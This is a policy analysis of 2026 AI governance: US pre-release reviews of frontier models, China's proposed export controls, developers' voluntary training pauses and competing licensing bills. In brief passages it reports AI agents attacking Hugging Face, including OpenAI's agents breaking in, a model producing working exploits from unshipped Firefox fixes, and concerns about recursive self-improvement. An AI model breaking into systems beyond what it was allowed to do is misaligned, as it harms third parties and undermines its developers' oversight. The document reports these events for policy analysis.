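Customers can switch quickly when they cannot use a leader's model. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on frontier models blocked requests for help from the company's security team. The team finished its analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, running on the company's own servers. A licensing delay could send customers to open-weight models in the same way, especially if those models were exempt.

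Extending the licence to foreign developers might not change much. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was known to have passed 10²⁶ training operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. A licence with a threshold of 10²⁶, as in the three American state laws, would therefore exempt Chinese models that compete with licensed American ones.

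A capability test could cover open-weight models, and the government could forbid American companies to host unapproved ones. That would slow law-abiding customers much more than criminals, who could run a downloaded copy. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped to users.

Supporters of licensing can reply that Chinese developers face other limits. A chip shortage restricts their training runs, although Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips. American companies can also close accounts used for distillation. Anthropic wants the US government to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation, though it competes with the Chinese laboratories and would benefit from both measures.

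Limits such as chip controls may give American leaders a longer lead over Chinese developers, and so more time for reviews, but the reviews would still delay them. If chip controls lengthened the lead from four months to six, a one-month review of the leader alone would cut it to five. China's own regulation is different because it could make Chinese developers wait as well.

### China's controls on its own releases

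In October 2026 China proposed export licences for the weights and other core technology of its most capable models. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the rule would cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models that rank in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. Foreign customers could still use a covered model through an app or online service, but running it on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. The proposal was still a draft in early December, but exporters have had to register the listed technologies since 16 October.

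It is unclear how strictly the rule would apply to a new open-weight release. The draft exempts technology that is already public and allows automatic approval of some open-source exports. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. It counts four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open-weight releases.

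Chinese developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models. Government pressure may explain part of this, but Alibaba had also kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*.

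If China reviewed open-weight releases for as long as the United States reviewed its leading developers' models, the public lead in the example would return to four months. But automatic approval would add almost no delay, and a refusal could stop a model's weights from spreading at all. Customers abroad could then use the model only through the Chinese developer's own service, and could not modify it or run it privately.

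### Slower spread without a slower frontier, and the reverse

A domestic licence can slow the spread of capabilities while barely affecting progress at the frontier. Suppose American developers need approval to release any model that reaches a fixed level of capability. The leader's review takes one month, and its research continues in the meantime. An American follower finishes an equivalent open-weight model in month 4, but its review takes three months because officials cannot reverse an open-weight release, so the model reaches the market in month 7.

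If a Chinese developer publishes a similar model in month 4, American customers get the capability on time. If the government bans American companies from hosting that model, most customers who obey the law have to wait for the American version or pay the leader's price. An entrant planning to sell the same capability for less may decide not to start, because it would have to pay for the licence and then compete with models already on the market.

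The reverse can happen if only leaders need training approval. In the earlier calendar, a one-month wait before each training run reduced a leader's output by 14%. Followers and entrants below a relative threshold could still copy existing abilities and sell them more cheaply, so those abilities would spread as fast as before.

This would not last indefinitely. With the same six-month cycles, an unlicensed follower four months behind would catch up in month 28, at the leader's fourth model. It would then have nothing to copy and would have to make its own advances. By then a domestic follower would also need approval to train, so new abilities would reach everyone later. A foreign follower without a licence could take the lead and keep advancing the frontier.

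## The United States' reviews of frontier models in 2026

These arguments came closest to a real test in 2026, when the US government began reviewing frontier models before release. That summer it delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while Chinese followers kept releasing theirs.

### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting burdensome regulation that would stifle innovation. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers may let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks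 for these reviews, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains, so a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model is capable enough to qualify for review.

The order also includes a clause, quoted by the Center for American Progress, stating that nothing in the section on these reviews authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

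An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days for its review. The White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, then cut the period to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. For a developer four months ahead of its nearest follower, a 90-day review would use up about three-quarters of its public lead, and a 30-day review about a quarter.

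Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider allowing for the voluntary period in their release schedules. But federal agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for the reviews, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The two best-known delays came before that date, so neither shows how long a review takes under the finished framework.

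### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls usually restrict what foreigners can buy, but these led Anthropic to take both models off the market altogether. Mythos 5 later returned on a limited basis, so the suspension ended on different days for different customers.

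By mid-July, the administration was also deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed people and relayed by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Both companies had previously chosen the partners for their restricted cybersecurity programmes themselves. The White House said participation was voluntary.

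The delay to GPT-5.6 is easier to measure, because Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch on 26 June. Instead, the company gave the model to a small group of partners that day, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model on 9 July. Most customers therefore waited 13 days, or longer if talks with officials had already pushed the launch back before 26 June.

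Until GPT-5.6 was delayed, outsiders could reasonably think that the government had singled out Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay as a sign that the policy applied more widely.

If followers lost no time, the thirteen-day delay would have cut a four-month lead by about a tenth, to about three and a half months. It probably did little to slow OpenAI's research, since the request concerned access to the finished model, not the training of the next one. In the six-month calendar, a delay like this postpones one release without lengthening the cycle.

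The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was more disruptive than the wait for GPT-5.6 because customers who had built products on the suspended models lost access overnight. A business that has been through a suspension may want a second supplier, so the leading developer could lose sales even after access returns. Anthropic kept the models, though, and could still sell its older ones.

### The developers that did not wait

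Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and neither company needed an American official's agreement. Kimi K3 gave customers a strong Chinese alternative within weeks of the American delays.

Moonshot presumably began work on Kimi K3 long before the reviews, so the reviews can hardly explain how good the model was. The delays may have brought Moonshot some customers, but that is hard to know because Kimi K3 was also cheaper.

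The suspension could even have slowed some followers. If Michael Kratsios is right that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3, Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 would have denied Moonshot answers it needed, unless it had already collected them.

American followers don't seem to have waited either. The Center for American Progress counts Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies developing frontier models, but it describes delays only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It describes "frontier" as a moving benchmark that covers models matching or exceeding the most advanced ones at the time. If officials use the term the same way, the reviews work like a relative threshold, exempting followers as long as their models are less advanced than the leaders'.

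However, being at the frontier does not fully explain which companies' models were delayed. The Center for American Progress counts Google DeepMind among the three American companies with a clear lead, yet describes no delay to a Google model. Anthropic, which had to withdraw two models, had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. The Center accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could delay one company's model while clearing a competitor's.

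That possibility matters for how fast frontier AI advances as well as for fairness. Equal delays would leave the order of the leading developers unchanged, but if officials delay only the one they dislike, another may take first place and the frontier may hardly slow. Investors would then have to judge a developer's relations with the government as well as its technology.

### A framework that few developers have read

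It is harder to tell whether reviews delayed later models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access at first. Either company might have limited access because officials asked it to or because it was following its own safety policy. OpenAI, for instance, had put Astra in its highest risk category for hacking.

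The framework would help settle this, but the White House has kept it secret. The administration finished it on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies that month. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* on 13 October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

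Leading developers kept releasing models that autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to AI regulation. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. Reviewing the four Google models one after another, at 30 days each, would have taken about four months, so officials must have worked faster, reviewed several models at once, started well before October or left some out.

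The White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations about the review framework, according to a Semafor report cited in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

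Only some companies have read the framework. They can prepare their evidence while still training a model and schedule the launch around the review, while other developers may find out what officials want only after they have spent the money on training. When the FDA published guidance on medical devices, companies of every size could read it, and reviews got shorter afterward.

The start-up with a new training method is in an especially difficult position because it cannot tell whether the government will want to review its model, what evidence officials will ask for or whether it can safely decline a "voluntary" request. This uncertainty might deter an investor before any official has heard of the company.

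So far this is an argument about incentives, supported by evidence that some companies know more than others. Proof that the secrecy did harm would require an example, such as a start-up that abandoned a training run or lost an investor because of it. The White House may also have briefed the largest companies only because they were the ones about to release covered models. Not knowing the rules hurts followers that are about to catch up, including open-weight developers, more than small developers well behind the frontier, which lose little because they will never face a review.

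### The delays that developers chose

Developers also held back models and stopped training on their own initiative, in some cases for much longer than OpenAI waited to release GPT-5.6.

| Delay | Who decided | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, from February | Anthropic | General release | About 4 months |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | Commerce Department | Customers' access | Varied by customer |
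| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Broad release | 13 days |
| OpenAI's latest models, August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| Next Claude model, from November | Anthropic | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks |

Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October. According to Tech Trenches, he thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The wait was about nine times as long as GPT-5.6's.

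In August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, though no licence required it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning work for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training in which its most capable models could use tools.

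Anthropic then delayed the start of pretraining for its next Claude model from November to January, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

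Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic wanted to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Smaller experiments are continuing, which should recover some of the lost time. But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security and safety work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, which could slow its research even after pretraining begins.

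A six-week training delay pushes back the next model and everything that depends on it. If a developer with a six-month cycle waited six weeks before every training run, it would complete almost a fifth fewer models. Anthropic has announced only one such delay, but says it will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

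Tech Trenches is unimpressed because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. But it notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. Since a false statement there would be legally risky, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to its competitors.

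Pauses like these can reduce the extra delay a licence causes. Suppose the law had required a six-week review before training in November, and Anthropic could have done its security work during the review. Anthropic would have lost little extra time, while a competitor that had planned no pause would have lost the full six weeks. A licence can therefore slow a less cautious leader more than a cautious one, even if their reviews take equally long.

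### How far these cases can be pushed

The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 is the only government delay with both a clear length and a stated alternative. It is a useful example of how a short release review affects a leading developer, but a poor guide to the average review, because officials had no finished framework and OpenAI had good reason to cooperate after the suspension of Anthropic's models.

There is no control group either. All the leading American developers worked under the same administration, and the Chinese developers that were not reviewed differed from them in chips, prices and access to customers. Safety incidents also happened in the same months, and some would have led developers to restrict their models without any official request. A comparison of release dates before and after June would therefore mix the effects of the reviews with those of the incidents.

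The White House disputes the cause of the GPT-5.6 delay, since it describes participation as voluntary. The Center for American Progress replies that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to everyone else. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", so OpenAI probably would not have waited without the request. But his statement does not show what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused.

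This evidence does not show whether the reviews slowed research. Developers do not publish when they finish training, and the voluntary pauses would make those dates hard to interpret anyway. If Anthropic's next model comes out late, the company's own six-week delay will be a better explanation than the suspension, because its researchers kept access to the models during the suspension.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rewrite

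Congress has not passed a licensing law. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but too few seats to override a presidential veto, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would cover far more of the industry than the 2026 reviews seem to. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

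- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. They would have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
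- **Very large frontier developers** have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. They would also have to hire an outside organisation to assess their safety continuously.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the last tier. It welcomes the lack of a revenue test in the first tier, since an earlier draft bill would have let a laboratory with rich investors and no sales train frontier models without any duties. Under the July text, such a laboratory would still avoid the annual audit, however much it spent, because the second tier has a revenue test as well as a spending test.

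A start-up whose one large training run used 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be in the first tier. It would have to write a report but would not need permission or an annual audit. The Commerce Department could also raise the thresholds as training got cheaper, so a follower covered by the 2026 thresholds would not necessarily stay covered.

The bill would license only the outside organisations that assess the largest developers. To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to issue an emergency order. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after again finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

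The bill would make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of such a risk. That would have made the Commerce Department's action of 12 June harder, at least if it rested on those grounds. But an emergency order could also cover development and internal use, so it could slow a leader's research directly, which the delay to GPT-5.6 probably did not do.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Politico reported that her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors with few people involved, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's version would let stricter state laws stand, according to her 19 November summary,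 as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer might then have to meet the federal rules as well as those of California, New York and Illinois, which would raise its fixed compliance costs.

### Bills that would require approval

Several other proposals are competing with the FRONTIER Act, and two would create a licence in the full sense.

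| Proposal | Who it would cover | Must officials approve a model first? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for richer ones | No, but Commerce could suspend it |
| SAFE AI Act, outline | Frontier laboratories | No, but officials would have emergency powers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with high AI revenue or research spending | No, but Commerce could ask a judge to block it |
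| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | They must take part in federal testing before deployment |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers at or above 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| National AI Charter Act, framework | Every AI company | Yes, for high-risk systems |

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), proposes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers over dangerous models. It gives no coverage threshold, so it does not show how many followers would have to comply.

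The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill covers developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts. Because spending alone is enough, it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which would escape the FRONTIER Act's audit. The draft would also stop every federal agency except the Commerce Department from seeking to suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting such powers after having to take two of its models off the market.

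Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would make federal testing compulsory and place the programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that deployed a covered model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. At the minimum fine, 13 days of deployment would cost a leading developer with billions in revenue only $13 million, so the testing requirement might need a larger penalty to bind the richest firms.

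A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (roughly, AI that surpasses people in most fields) and create a federal department for AI. Developers would need authorisation to develop or distribute other advanced models, and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

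The bill's general threshold is 10²⁵ operations, which the new department would adjust every year. On the earlier forecast, that threshold would cover about 16 developers in 2026, roughly twice as many as a threshold of 10²⁶. All of them would have to stop training covered models until the department had its staff and rules in place, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains. The pause would therefore delay both American leaders and followers. The bill calls for international agreements, but Chinese developers could keep training until other countries signed them. Both versions of the bill remain in committee.

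### A waiting period for the leader's own research

In his November essay, Amodei suggests a narrower rule, aimed at recursive self-improvement. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself for any new model that advances the frontier, except for safety work. Amodei also calls for independent testing and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

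Unlike an ordinary release review, this waiting period would keep the leading developer from using its best model for research. The effect would depend on how much the model speeds up that research. Suppose a developer has a six-month cycle and its new model makes research 10% faster than the old one did. Waiting 60 to 90 days to use it would reduce the developer's progress in that cycle by about 3% to 4.5%. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the reduction would be 16% to 25%.

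The rule would therefore have little effect on a leader whose models are modest research assistants, but a large effect on one close to automating its research. If the law copied Anthropic's wording and covered only models that advance the frontier, a follower could immediately use a model that matched an existing one, and would gain on the leader each time the leader had to wait.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents write the law and shut out everyone behind them. His objection would be fair if followers also had to pay for embedded evaluators and independent tests. It is less persuasive against the waiting period, which would slow the leader most. Casar, by contrast, argues that slowing development is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.
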